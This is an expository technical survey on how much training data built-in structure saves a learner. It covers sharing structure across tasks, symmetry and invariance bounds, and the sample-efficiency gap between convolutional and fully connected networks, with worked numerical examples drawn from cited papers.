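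This flexibility increases the information needed to identify a structure. Identifying an arbitrary graph with 64 nodes and 128 links takes 683 bits, but a learner that can choose the wrapped grid from a list of three forms needs only about 289. These tests used 1,000 features, which may be enough data to hide the difference, so they don't settle which program does better when data are scarce.

Searching is no easier without a list of forms. Lake and colleagues call the problem generally intractable and use a search that may miss the best graph. They also had to raise β to 18 to get interpretable graphs for the largest collections, and they know of no general rule for setting β.

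The other drawback is that the program draws a ring without identifying it as a ring, so it has no general form to carry over to the next problem. Kemp gives the example of a monkey that joins a troop and defeats its top-ranked member. An observer who knows that troops form dominance orders can predict that the newcomer will dominate all the others, but one who knows only that links are few can't conclude much from a single contest.

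### Sharing the cost between tasks

If several tasks have the same form, a learner needs to discover it only once. Suppose that identifying the shared part takes b bits, and that each task then takes another a bits. For n tasks, the total is b + na bits, or

a + b/n bits per task.

The proof from the first section converts this into examples. Suppose the learner has m examples of each task and chooses rules that fit all of them. If the average error of its rules over the n tasks is above ε, the chance that they fit all nm examples is at most e^(−εnm). The union bound then gives

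m ≥ (1/ε)(0.693(a + b/n) + ln(1/δ)/n).

A hypothetical device has 64 sensors wired in an unknown order, and their true layout is the wrapped 8-by-8 grid. Identifying the form and the layout takes 288.6 bits. We assume that each task, such as recognising a particular pattern, takes 20 bits once the layout is known. The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Number of tasks | Bits per task | Examples per task |
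|---|---|---|
| 1 | 309 | 2,169 |
| 10 | 49 | 342 |
| 100 | 23 | 159 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 141 |

With a hundred tasks, the layout adds only about 3 bits to each. So even information that takes many bits to learn, such as which sensor sits where, adds little to each task if enough tasks share it.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) proves a general theorem about learning a bias from related tasks. The learner receives a family of hypothesis spaces instead of one. It sees examples from n tasks, drawn at random from an environment of related tasks, and picks the space whose best hypotheses make the fewest errors on average. The theorem allows infinite spaces and tasks that no hypothesis fits perfectly. For neural networks that share a set of features, the number of examples needed per task scales as a + b/n, where a measures the difficulty of a task when the right features are known,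 and b measures the complexity of the possible features.

Baxter also proved that if a space works well on enough tasks, it will probably contain good hypotheses for new tasks from the same environment. The number of tasks needed grows in proportion to b. Many examples of a single task aren't enough, because the learner could pick up a bias that suits only that task.

The theorem is much more useful for showing these growth rates than for calculating actual numbers. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, its condition requires about 130,000 tasks even if the family contains only one hypothesis space, which leaves nothing to choose. In practice, far fewer can be enough. Baxter describes an experiment in which a program learned a measure of distance from 400 Japanese characters and then used it successfully to learn 2,600 others.

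More tasks won't help if no space in the family suits the environment. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) accept the same limit for people in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, where they argue that some constraints on what a learner considers must be innate, but that the learner can learn the rest.

### People who carry a form to new material

Kemp tested whether people carry a form from one set of items to another. Twelve participants learned who sent red envelopes to whom in a company of four or five people. They then suggested how a six-person company in the same industry might work. When the first company was a chain, ring, partition, hierarchy or order, at least five of the twelve suggested a company of the same form. When its links followed no simple pattern, no suggestion came up more than twice.

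In a second experiment, ten participants saw one envelope pass between a known employee and a new one, then predicted all the newcomer's other exchanges. For chains, partitions, hierarchies and orders, at least half the participants made the predictions that fitted the form. One example was enough in both experiments. But the participants were adults who already knew about chains of command and cliques, so they probably chose from forms they had learned long before.

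A later study, *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* (Mark, Moran and colleagues, 2020), exposed people to the form during the experiment. Participants had to learn graphs whose nodes were pictures, but they saw only pairs of linked pictures. Some graphs were hexagonal grids, and others consisted of communities, which are groups of closely linked nodes with a few connections between the groups. Every node had six neighbours in both kinds of graph, so participants couldn't identify the form by counting neighbours.

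On the first day, each participant learned two graphs of the same form with different pictures. On the second day, they learned a third graph with new pictures. This graph had the same form as the first two for one group and a different form for the other.

In the first experiment, the researchers left some links out of the hexagonal grid on the second day, then asked which of two pictures was closer to a target. The two were equally close based on the links participants had seen, but one was closer if the missing links existed. Participants who had learned hexagonal grids the day before could infer the missing links. In the second experiment, participants who had learned communities navigated in ways that suited communities.

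Mark and colleagues explain this with a model that stores the pattern of links separately from the pictures. Given a new set of pictures, the model infers which known form fits, how large the graph is and which picture belongs at each node. A model that stores only associations between pictures could not explain the inferences about missing links.

Participants who knew the form still had to learn where the pictures went in each new graph. There are 36! ways to place 36 pictures on a grid, so specifying the placement takes up to 138 bits. The model also starts with both forms in memory, so it shows how a learner might choose between known forms and apply them to new material, but not how anyone acquires a form.

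### Learning the layout of scrambled images

Photographs provide a direct test of how much data it takes to learn a grid. Their pixels lie on a grid, which a convolutional network has built in through its local filters. Rearranging the pixels of every photograph in the same way preserves all their information but makes the network's assumption about neighbouring pixels false.

*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (Ivan, 2019) compares a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each trained on normal and scrambled images. Scrambling should make no difference to the fully connected network, because it treats its inputs as an unordered list.

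| Images | Convolutional, normal | Convolutional, scrambled | Fully connected, normal | Fully connected, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Clothing | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

On scrambled images, the convolutional network did slightly worse than the network with no grid. The loss was largest for photographs, the most varied of the three collections. Accuracy also fell considerably when Ivan only cut each photograph into sixteen squares and shuffled those. With filters that covered pixels spaced further apart, accuracy on fully scrambled photographs rose to 62%, so a less local bias recovered a little of the lost accuracy.

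A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so specifying where each scrambled pixel belongs takes about 8,766 bits. The learner needs this information only once because all the images are scrambled the same way. If each image were scrambled differently, the learner would need that much information again for every image.

Dao, Sohoni and colleagues (2021) showed in *Kaleidoscope* that a network can learn to undo the scrambling. There are too many rearrangements of 1,024 pixels to search through, and networks usually learn by making small adjustments to numbers, which can't jump from one rearrangement to another. They therefore designed a layer that blends values in pairs over a series of steps. For 1,024 pixels, twenty steps with 40,960 adjustable numbers in total can produce any rearrangement and blends in between, so training can approach the right one gradually. A general layer that mixes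 all the pixels would need over a million adjustable numbers.

With the learned rearrangement in front of it, a convolutional network reached 93.6% on scrambled CIFAR-10, compared with 84.4% for the baseline and 94.9% on unscrambled images. The rearrangement therefore recovered about seven eighths of the accuracy lost to scrambling. This baseline is much better than Ivan's 57.3% because the networks and training differ, so only comparisons within each experiment are informative. The convolutional network still had the grid built in, and the new layer learned where each pixel belonged on it.

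Another approach is to work out the pixel layout before training the main network. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so pixels that vary together probably lie close together. In 2007, Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used this idea in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* and found that about a thousand images were enough to recover the approximate positions of about a thousand pixels, which is roughly nine bits of information about the layout per image.

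So few images are enough because the correlations between neighbours, like strong links in a network, are much larger than the correlations of about 0.03 that chance produces in a thousand images. The method also needs no labels. A label that picks one of ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so a learner that had to infer the layout from labels alone would need at least 2,600 of them.

*URLOST* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) built on this idea. It measures how much information each pair of pixels shares and uses this to sort the pixels into 64 clusters, which are rough substitutes for the square patches that image networks normally use. The pixels within each cluster are still in an arbitrary order, so a further layer learns to line the clusters up with one another. The main network then trains by filling in hidden clusters.

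Yun and colleagues tested what the network had learned by training a simple classifier on its output. The classifier reached 86.4% accuracy on scrambled CIFAR-10. A standard method based on a convolutional network fell from 90.7% on normal images to 47.9% on scrambled ones. A version of the fill-in method that hid single pixels, and so needed no layout, scored 56.7% on both. Learning a rough layout without labels therefore raised accuracy on scrambled images by about 30 percentage points over the single-pixel version.

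We know that scrambled photographs have a grid to find. Yun and colleagues also tried two kinds of data with no known layout: recordings of more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, and gene activity in tumours. Their method matched two neural responses to the same picture with 78.8% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for the best alternative, and identified types of cancer with 94.9% accuracy, compared with 94.2%. These gains are much smaller than those for photographs. Such data may have less layout to find, or clusters may describe that layout poorly.

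## How much data does a known symmetry save?

A designer who doesn't know how the parts of the data are laid out may still know that certain changes to them don't affect the answer. For example, turning a microscope slide around doesn't change whether the tissue on it contains a tumour. Such a fact is a symmetry, and a learner that has it built in doesn't need examples to discover it.

### Four turns of a square

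A square picture still fits its frame after a turn of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. These four turns form a group, which means that any two in succession equal one of the four, and each has a turn that undoes it. The pictures these turns produce from one picture are its orbit. If the right label is the same throughout every orbit, we call it invariant, and one labelled picture then gives the learner the label of every picture in its orbit.

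A 3-by-3 grid of squares, each black or white, can form 2⁹ = 512 pictures, which fall into 140 orbits under quarter turns. That is slightly more than a quarter of 512 because some pictures, such as the all-white one, look the same after a turn. A learner that assumes nothing must find 512 one-bit labels, while a learner that knows the symmetry must find 140. At an error of 10% and a confidence of 95%, the formula from the first section gives about 3,580 examples without the symmetry and about 1,000 with it.

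We can also count the saving in bits per picture. Picking out one of 512 pictures takes nine bits. If a picture has four distinct versions, two of those bits record only its orientation, which doesn't affect the label. In general, a group with |G| members makes log₂|G| bits of each input redundant. Dropping two bits from every input leaves a quarter as many distinct inputs, so the learner has about a quarter as many labels to find.

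### Smooth functions

That count treats every label as unrelated to the others. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved that the factor of |G| also holds for smooth functions. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new point from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points, with a penalty that keeps the fitted function smooth. To build in a symmetry, we use a similarity score that treats all the members of an orbit as the same point. The squared error then falls in proportion to

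(σ²V/n)^(2s/(2s+d)),

where n is the number of examples, σ² is the variance of the noise and s is the smoothness of the target. The symmetry enters through V and d, the volume and dimension of the quotient space, which is what remains of the input space when we shrink each orbit to a single point. No other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

Building in a finite symmetry group G doesn't change the dimension of the input space, but it divides the volume by |G|, the number of symmetries in the group. This has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples, n, by |G|. For instance, if each example is a set of five measurements whose order doesn't matter, there are 5! = 120 ways to order them, so 1,000 examples with the symmetry built in are equivalent to 120,000 without it.

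A continuous group can lower the dimension d. If a function on a globe depends only on latitude, rotating the globe about its axis by any angle leaves the function unchanged. The orbits are circles of latitude and the quotient space is a line from pole to pole, so d falls from 2 to 1. By the earlier table of dimensions, a squared error of 0.01 with s = 2 then takes about 320 examples instead of 1,000. For an error of 0.0001, again ignoring constants, the number falls from a million to 100,000. The saving grows as the target error shrinks, whereas a finite group always saves the same factor. The theorem also has a factor that compares the volumes of the two spaces, which equals 1 for the globe.

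The proof works by counting waves. Every smooth function on a circle is a sum of sine and cosine waves, and the amount of data a learner needs depends on how many of them it has to fit. There are 201 waves with at most 100 cycles, counting the constant. If the function is known to be unchanged by a quarter turn, the learner only has to fit the waves whose number of cycles is a multiple of four, which leaves 51, about a quarter. On the globe, waves are ranked by degree, which measures how fine they are. There are 961 waves up to degree 30, and only 31 of them are the same all the way round the axis. That fraction shrinks as we include finer waves.

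Tahmasebi and Jegelka extended this count to a very general class of spaces and groups. The main difficulty is that a quotient space can have edges even if the original space has none. Folding a circle in half along a mirror line gives a semicircle with two ends, and they had to work out how symmetric functions behave there. (They level off.)

The theorem compares the data needed to learn the hardest symmetric function with the data needed to learn the hardest function of any kind. A learner without the symmetry built in might still learn it from little extra data, and building it in would then save much less data than the theorem suggests.

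### Measuring the saving

Ahmed Adly tried to measure the saving directly in *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate*. The inputs were points in a flat ring, and the label depended only on the angle, with n evenly spaced positive petals and negative gaps between them. Turning the ring by one nth of a circle moves each petal onto the next, so the rotation group has n members. Adly used seven values of n from 1 to 12, flipped 5% of the labels at random, and trained five networks with 1,185 parameters each:

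- The symmetric network processed all n rotated copies of a point and averaged the outputs.
- The plain network had no constraint.
- The weight-decay network was a plain one with a penalty on large weights, set to limit its flexibility about as much as the averaging did.
- The wrong-rotation network averaged over n copies like the symmetric one, but spaced them at 0.7 times the right angle.
- The augmented network trained on all n rotated copies but used only one copy of each test point.

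The table gives the smallest training set size at which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. The sizes tested doubled at each step from 50 to 6,400, and a dash means no size met this threshold.

| Petals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 50 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Plain | 50 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 800 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Weight decay | 50 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 800 | – | – |
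| Wrong rotations | 50 | 200 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 | 6,400 | – |
| Augmented | 50 | 200 | – | – | – | – | – |

With twelve petals, the plain network needed 16 times as many examples as the symmetric one, while the theory predicts 12 times as many. More petals make the task harder for every network, so Adly looked at how this ratio changes with the number of petals, n. If the ratio equals n, it doubles whenever n doubles, and the slope of its logarithm against log n is 1. The measured slope was 1.28, so the ratio grew by a factor of about 2.4 with each doubling of n.

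The exact slope of 1.28 is not reliable. Resampling the seven group sizes gives a 95% interval of 0.92 to 2.05. A smaller replication gives a wider interval, −0.63 to 1.72, which also allows for differences between runs and includes zero. The average slope in that replication was 0.54, so its interval doesn't directly measure the uncertainty of 1.28. Its ratio at twelve petals was only 2, and its slope fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as the target accuracy rose from 70% to 85%.

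Adly also ran a test with more closely spaced training-set sizes, which gave a slope of −0.82 and an interval of −4.82 to 1.71. This test was inconclusive because it covered only three group sizes and stopped at 1,600 examples, before the plain network had learned eight petals. A further weakness is that Adly chose to analyse the ratio only after seeing the data.

Across the main run and the replication, the symmetric network usually needed fewer examples than the plain one and never needed more. This is reasonable evidence of a saving, but it doesn't confirm that the saving equals n. The symmetric network also does n times as much computation per example, so it may not save computing time.

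### Wrong rotations and rotated copies

Averaging over the wrong rotations was worse than not averaging at all. With three or more petals, the wrong-rotation network needed at least four times as many examples as the plain one, and with twelve petals it never reached the target. Its slope relative to the plain network was −0.77, with an interval of −1.93 to 1.48, which includes zero. But the slope measures only how the penalty changes with n, and a constant fourfold penalty would have a slope of zero, so the table is better evidence of the harm. The comparison with the symmetric network is clearer still, since the two slopes differ by 1.97, with an interval of 0.79 to 3.26.

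The petals follow a wave with n cycles around the ring, and averaging over the wrong angles largely cancels it. For three or more petals, only about 10% to 18% of the wave's height remains. The weight-decay network also did no better than the plain one, so the symmetric network's advantage depends on having the right symmetry group, not on averaging or reduced flexibility in general.

The augmented network failed at every size from three petals up. In the replication, Adly added a version that averaged its predictions over the n rotations at test time. Its accuracy was identical to the symmetric network's after every pass through the training data.

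The match was inevitable because of how the augmented network was trained. Augmentation usually trains a network to label each rotated copy correctly by itself. Here, training corrected only the average output over all the copies, which is also what the symmetric network learns to get right. The augmented network was never trained to classify a test point from a single copy, so its failure at that task is little evidence about ordinary augmentation. The exact match also wouldn't extend to networks that build a symmetry into their internal layers.

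### What averaging is worth

This match may seem to conflict with Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, who proved that symmetric models have an advantage. Their theorem takes any predictor f, however it learned, and compares it with f̄, its average over the group. If the right answer is symmetric and all orientations of an input are equally likely, then

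squared error of f − squared error of f̄ = average of (f − f̄)².

The difference f − f̄ is the asymmetric part of the predictor. It averages to zero over every orbit, so it can't help predict a symmetric target and only adds error. The theorem also covers equivariant models, whose output transforms with the input. For example, rotating a molecule rotates the predicted force on one of its atoms.

Adly's augmented network is an example of f when it uses one copy of each test point, and of f̄ when it averages over all of them. The theorem therefore concerns the gap between the two, and doesn't imply any gap between f̄ and a network with the symmetry built in. Elesedy and Zaidi noted that averaging at test time helps whatever function a network has learned. Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, found that for networks that compute only linear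 functions, augmentation and built-in symmetry lead to the same best solution and have the same points where training can stall.

The size of the symmetry group is not always a good guide to how much data the symmetry saves. Suppose a learner fits a weighted sum of ten independent inputs to 31 examples, with noise of variance 1. Its expected squared error, beyond the noise, is 10/(31 − 10 − 1) = 0.5. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, all ten weights should be equal, which leaves one number to estimate instead of ten. Averaging the fitted weights then cuts this error by nine tenths, to 0.05. Without averaging, the learner would need 211 examples to do as well, and a learner that fits a single weight from the start would need 22.

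The saving is therefore at most about tenfold, even though the group has 10! = 3,628,800 members. Weighted sums are such a small class of functions that most of those reorderings add no further restriction. The saving reaches the full factor of |G| only when the learner could otherwise give unrelated answers to the different members of an orbit.

Averaging a more complicated predictor over all 3.6 million orderings would be impractical, but a small sample is nearly as good. In *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2025) proved that exact symmetry requires averaging over all |G| members if the set of functions is rich enough. Approximate symmetry requires a number proportional to log|G|. With ten inputs, about 400 orderings are enough to reduce the average of (f − f̄)² to a tenth of its original value, which by Elesedy and Zaidi's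 formula keeps at least nine tenths of the benefit. This shortcut saves computation but doesn't change how many examples the learner needs.

### When some orientations are more common

Elesedy and Zaidi's assumption that all orientations are equally likely often fails. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, tested it by training a classifier to tell original data from randomly rotated copies. If all orientations were equally likely, no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy. Theirs reached 98% on QM9, a collection of small molecules, and over 90% on ModelNet40, a collection of computer models of objects.

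Training on rotated copies reduced accuracy on the original ModelNet40 test set from 78% to 62%. An object's orientation helps identify it, and random rotation removes that information. Molecules in the QM7b dataset also have preferred orientations, but there the same training roughly halved the error in predicting the dipole moment, a measure of how charge is distributed. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that symmetry helps with these molecules because small groups of atoms face in more varied directions than whole molecules do. They confirmed this difference in QM9, but did not show that it causes the benefit.

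In linear regression with more examples than input variables, building in a true symmetry during training always helps, even if some orientations are more common in the data. Averaging the model over the symmetry after training can instead make its error arbitrarily large, because the model may have relied on asymmetric features that happen to be correlated with the symmetric ones.

### When the symmetry is only approximate

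If labels differ within an orbit, the symmetry is false there. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) calls this incorrect equivariance, and uses "extrinsic" for cases where the transformed inputs never occur in the data. An invariant model gives the same answer for the whole orbit, so it must get the less common labels wrong. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) states that the model's error is therefore at least the total probability of those labels. For example, suppose every handwritten 6 becomes a 9 when turned upside down, and 6s and 9s each make up a tenth of the digits. A model that is invariant to half turns will then mislabel at least a tenth of all digits, however much data it has.

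A slightly false symmetry can still be worth assuming when data are scarce. Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, calculated when to give it up. In their model, a linear rule turns one ring of d numbers into another. An arbitrary rule has d² weights, while a rule that treats all positions alike, as a convolutional network does, has only d. The true rule is symmetric except for a deviation of size v. Leaving out small corrections, the squared error after n examples is

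v² + σ²d/n with the symmetry, and σ²d²/n without it.

The symmetric learner has fewer weights to estimate, but its error can never fall below v². The two errors are equal at

n* = σ²d(d − 1)/v².

For d = 12, σ = 0.5 and v = 0.1, this gives a predicted crossover of 3,300 examples, and the measured crossover was 3,357. With v = 0.4, the prediction was 206 and the measurement 224. Halving the deviation therefore quadruples the number of examples up to which assuming the symmetry helps.

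When a symmetry is partly broken by random deviations, a partial constraint, such as treating alike only positions that are three apart, is never the best choice in this model. Each extra weight captures the same share of the deviation and adds the same amount of noise, so if one extra weight helps, they all do. A partial constraint is useful when the deviation has a pattern. For a target that was nearly unchanged by shifts of three positions, full symmetry did best up to about 50 examples, the partial constraint from 80 to 2,500, and no symmetry from 5,000.

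Small nonlinear networks showed a similar crossover. With v = 0.4, the symmetric network was more accurate at 800 examples and less accurate at 3,200. Mohammad and colleagues haven't estimated v for any real dataset, so a designer can't yet use the formula to decide when to drop a symmetry.

The all-or-nothing result is presented as a challenge to treating symmetry as a matter of degree, but it comes from comparing only hard constraints. In the same model, a soft bias does better than either extreme. At the crossover, full symmetry adds v² to the error by ignoring the deviation, and dropping the symmetry adds the same amount through noise. If the learner instead estimates the deviation and halves its estimate, the remaining error in the deviation and the noise each add v²/4, for a total of v²/2. The right amount of shrinkage depends on v, which the designer usually won't know, but the designer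 can choose the amount by cross-validation.

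## Why do convolutional networks need fewer examples than fully connected ones?

A convolutional network applies the same rule at every position in an image, which builds in a symmetry. It also combines only pixels that are close together. A designer can build in either assumption without the other, so we can ask how much data each one saves.

### Three ways to connect 64 pixels

Suppose a layer takes an 8-by-8 image with its opposite edges joined, like the grid in the 64-node network, and computes one new number for each of the 64 positions. It computes each number by taking a weighted sum of pixel values and applying a fixed nonlinear function to the sum.

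- In a fully connected layer, every sum includes all 64 pixels and has its own weights, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights.
- In a locally connected layer, every sum includes only the 3-by-3 square around its position, still with its own weights, which makes 64 × 9 = 576.
- In a convolutional layer, all 64 sums use the same nine weights, called a filter.

Locality, the assumption that only neighbours interact, removes about six sevenths of the weights. Weight sharing, the assumption that the same rule applies everywhere, then divides the number of remaining weights by 64.

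Having fewer weights doesn't by itself explain needing fewer examples. A fully connected layer can do whatever the convolutional one does, by setting 55 of the 64 weights in each sum to zero and repeating the other nine across sums. Training might find that solution every time, and we can't rule this out by counting weights. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, also tested the effect of weight count by training networks of many widths and depths on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The convolutional ones were more accurate whatever the number of weights. To explain the difference, we have to look at how training chooses among the functions a network can represent.

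### Training that ignores the axes

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?*, attribute the difference to a symmetry in how fully connected networks are trained. Common training methods for these networks work equally well if we rotate all the inputs.

An image with d pixels is a point in d-dimensional space. Rotation here means rotating that space, not turning the picture. It mixes the pixel values while preserving all lengths and angles. For an image with two pixels, a 45-degree rotation turns the values a and b into (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. After a general rotation, each new value is a mixture of all the old pixels, so the new values have no meaningful neighbours.

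The simplest case is a single weighted sum, w·x, trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Each step is

w ← w − η Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ,

where the sum runs over the training examples and η sets the step size. If we rotate both the inputs and the starting weights, every product w·xᵢ stays the same. The step adds the same multiples of the inputs as before, so the new weights are the old ones rotated. This is true after any number of steps, so the trained network gives a rotated test image the label it would have given the original.

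In practice nobody rotates the starting weights, but they are usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution that rotation doesn't change, so a rotated set of weights is exactly as likely as the original. The argument extends to deep networks because only the first layer takes the pixels as input, and the argument applies to each unit in that layer separately.

Such a learner can therefore use a new image only through its dot products with the training images. Li and colleagues show how limiting this is using images of d pixels, in which one pixel is +1 or −1 and the rest are zero. The label is the sign of the nonzero pixel. With at most d/2 training examples, at least half the time the new image's nonzero pixel is in a position where no training image has one. Its dot product with every training image is then zero whichever sign the pixel has, so the learner can only guess. For 1,024 pixels,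 the error is therefore at least 25% after 512 examples. A network that multiplies every pixel by one shared weight and adds up the results only has to learn the sign of that weight, which takes one example.

Reordering the pixels is one kind of rotation, so scrambling the photographs made no difference to the fully connected network in the tests described earlier.

### A gap of d squared

Li and colleagues' main theorem concerns images of 2d independent Gaussian pixel values, labeled by which half has the larger sum of squares. They proved that any training method unaffected by rotating the data needs on the order of d² examples to get below a certain fixed error, however wide or deep the network. The number of examples a two-layer convolutional network needs depends only on the required error and confidence. This network squares the pixels and adds them up within each half, so it only has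 to learn how to weigh the two totals against each other.

The proof of the lower limit counts bits. Gaussian inputs look the same after a rotation, so a learner that succeeds on this task must succeed equally well on every rotated version of it. It therefore has to pick out the right rule from all the rotated ones. A rotation of d-dimensional space has d(d − 1)/2 independent angles, and the number of rules that differ noticeably from one another is at least

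(C/ε)^(d(d−1)/2)

for some constant C, where ε is the smallest difference that counts. Each label provides at most one bit, so the learner needs a fixed number of bits, and hence of examples, for every angle. With 1,024 pixels, d is 512 and there are 130,816 angles.

The theorem leaves C unspecified, so it gives no actual number of examples. A companion result does. Here the label is a weighted sum of the squares of d pixels, with unknown weights, and the learner must predict its value. To bring the squared error down to a fraction ε of the average squared label, a learner indifferent to rotation needs at least

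(1 − ε)d(d + 3)/2 − 1

examples, and a convolutional network needs at most d. At ε = 0.1, that is 1,929 examples against 64 for an 8-by-8 image, and about 473,000 against 1,024 for a 32-by-32 one. A learner that doesn't know the axes has to allow for products of different pixels as well as squares. With 64 pixels there are 2,016 such products, one for every possible link in the 64-node network.

### Adam and the order of the pixels

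Many people train networks with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Its results therefore depend on the axes, so the d² theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover the similar method AdaGrad or penalties on the absolute size of the weights.

In a fully connected network, all of these methods still ignore the order of the pixels, and Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap that applies to them. Each image is a row of d pixels, all black except for two white ones, and the learner must decide whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. A learner that ignores pixel order needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its average error to 25%. A convolutional network needs at most log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples to make no errors, with probability 1 − δ. For 1,024 pixels and 95% confidence, the fully connected network needs at least 103 examples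 and the convolutional network at most 7.

If pixels 8 and 9 are black in every training image, swapping them leaves the training set unchanged but turns a test image with pixels 7 and 8 white into one with pixels 7 and 9 white. A fully connected network must treat these two images alike, although their labels differ because only the first has adjacent white pixels. A convolutional network applies one filter at all positions, so it responds the same way to every adjacent pair and needs only one example of each kind.

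### Where the bias lies

In these theorems, the bias comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the training rule together. If a fully connected network started with a convolutional network's weights, its training would not be rotation-invariant and the limits wouldn't apply, even though its architecture would be the same. So we can't determine a network's bias just from the functions it can represent.

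Andrew Ng had shown earlier that every rotation-invariant method needs many examples on some task, but the hard task could differ from method to method. Since there are endless possible settings for step sizes and penalties, this left open whether a better setting might let a fully connected network learn a given task from fewer examples. Li and colleagues used Gaussian inputs, which are distributed the same way in every direction, to identify a single task that is hard under all the settings their theorem covers.

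Their main task still favours the convolutional network, because the network adds up pixels over exactly the two halves that the label compares. Its designer has therefore supplied most of the answer, and small filters and shared weights contribute little.

A learner that treats all pixel orders alike can still discover the order from data. The method described earlier recovered a pixel layout from photographs by using the similarity of neighbouring pixels. But the pixels in the Gaussian task are independent, so their values contain no information about their positions.

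### Separating locality from weight sharing

In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) designed a task that is more like recognising a cat wherever it sits in a picture. Each image has k patches of d pixels. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed but unknown pattern, either as it is or with all its signs reversed, and the learner must classify which version is present. Every pixel also has Gaussian noise with variance σ².

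Each network has k units. A fully connected unit takes the whole image as input, while locally connected and convolutional units each take one patch. The convolutional units also share their weights. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and its last column is for a 32-by-32 image cut into 16 patches of 64 pixels.

| Network | Weights | Examples needed | For k = 16, d = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
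| Fully connected | k²d | at least σ²k²d | 16,384σ² |
| Locally connected | kd | between σ²kd and σ²k(k + d) | 1,024σ² to 1,280σ² |
| Convolutional | d | at most σ²(k + d) | 80σ² |

On these figures, locality reduces the data needed by a factor of about 13 or more, and weight sharing does so again.

Without weight sharing, the network must learn the pattern separately in each patch. Only one image in k shows the pattern in any given patch, so the network needs k times as many images. Without locality, it must also learn which pixels belong to each patch. The pattern for each patch could lie in any direction in the space of all kd pixels instead of the d pixels of that patch, which multiplies the number of examples needed by k again. So each assumption should save a factor of k, or 16 here. The proven factors are a little smaller because the upper limits contain k + d instead of the expected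 d. Lahoti and colleagues think the extra k may come from their analysis of gradient descent, or that learning quickly may really require more examples.

The upper limits hold for a specific training method that takes two steps of gradient descent. After the first step, the weights are weakly aligned with the pattern. This lets a threshold in each unit block most patches that contain only noise, and the second step recovers the pattern from the patches that get through.

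The numbers in the last column are useful only as ratios between growth rates. The noise variance must be at most about 1/k, and the guarantee for the locally connected network also requires at least 80k·ln(kd) examples, about 8,900 here, however little noise there is. For an image this small, the theorems don't prove that the locally connected network needs fewer examples than the fully connected one. The gap they prove appears as the patches get larger.

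Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, proved that local filters reduce the upper limit on error for new data, but that very local filters can represent fewer functions. They trace this trade-off to the uncertainty principle, by which a filter that covers only a few pixels can't isolate a narrow range of spatial frequencies. They also found that some forms of weight sharing that don't respect any symmetry have similar guarantees to forms that do. In the forms without symmetry, the guarantee seems to come from the weight sharing itself.

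### When positions are correlated

Lahoti and colleagues assumed that the noise in each patch was independent. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) worked out what happens when different positions vary together. They trained convolutional and locally connected networks to imitate a small convolutional network. Each training step used one new random example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. Each input had P positions, each with a large number D of Gaussian features.

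When the P positions are independent, a locally connected network follows exactly the same path during training as a convolutional network, but needs P times as many examples. This is because each example corrects the convolutional network's shared filter once for every position, while each filter in the locally connected network is corrected only at its own position. Earlier results gave this factor as a limit or a growth rate, but here it holds throughout training.

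Correlations between positions reduce this advantage and can reverse it. In a test with four positions and a correlation of 0.5, the locally connected network learned faster than the convolutional one. With noisy labels and a small fixed step size, it also ended with a lower error. The shared filter produces related errors at correlated positions, which add up, whereas the errors of separate filters partly cancel. For six positions with a correlation of 0.5, Mori and Weber's formula gives the convolutional network about 3.2 times the final error of the locally connected one.

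That comparison uses the same step size for both networks. When Mori and Weber chose the best constant step size for each network and each length of training, the locally connected network did better in short runs with strong correlations, and the convolutional network did better in long ones. Weight sharing therefore still helps in long runs, but the advantage is no longer a simple factor of P.

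In measurements, a convolutional network needed a number of examples proportional to D when its filter was the same size as the target's, and proportional to D·log D when its filter was larger. The larger filter needs more examples because the target's filter fits inside it at several offsets. Training takes a long time to select one of these offsets, because small random differences in the starting weights must first grow large enough to favor it.

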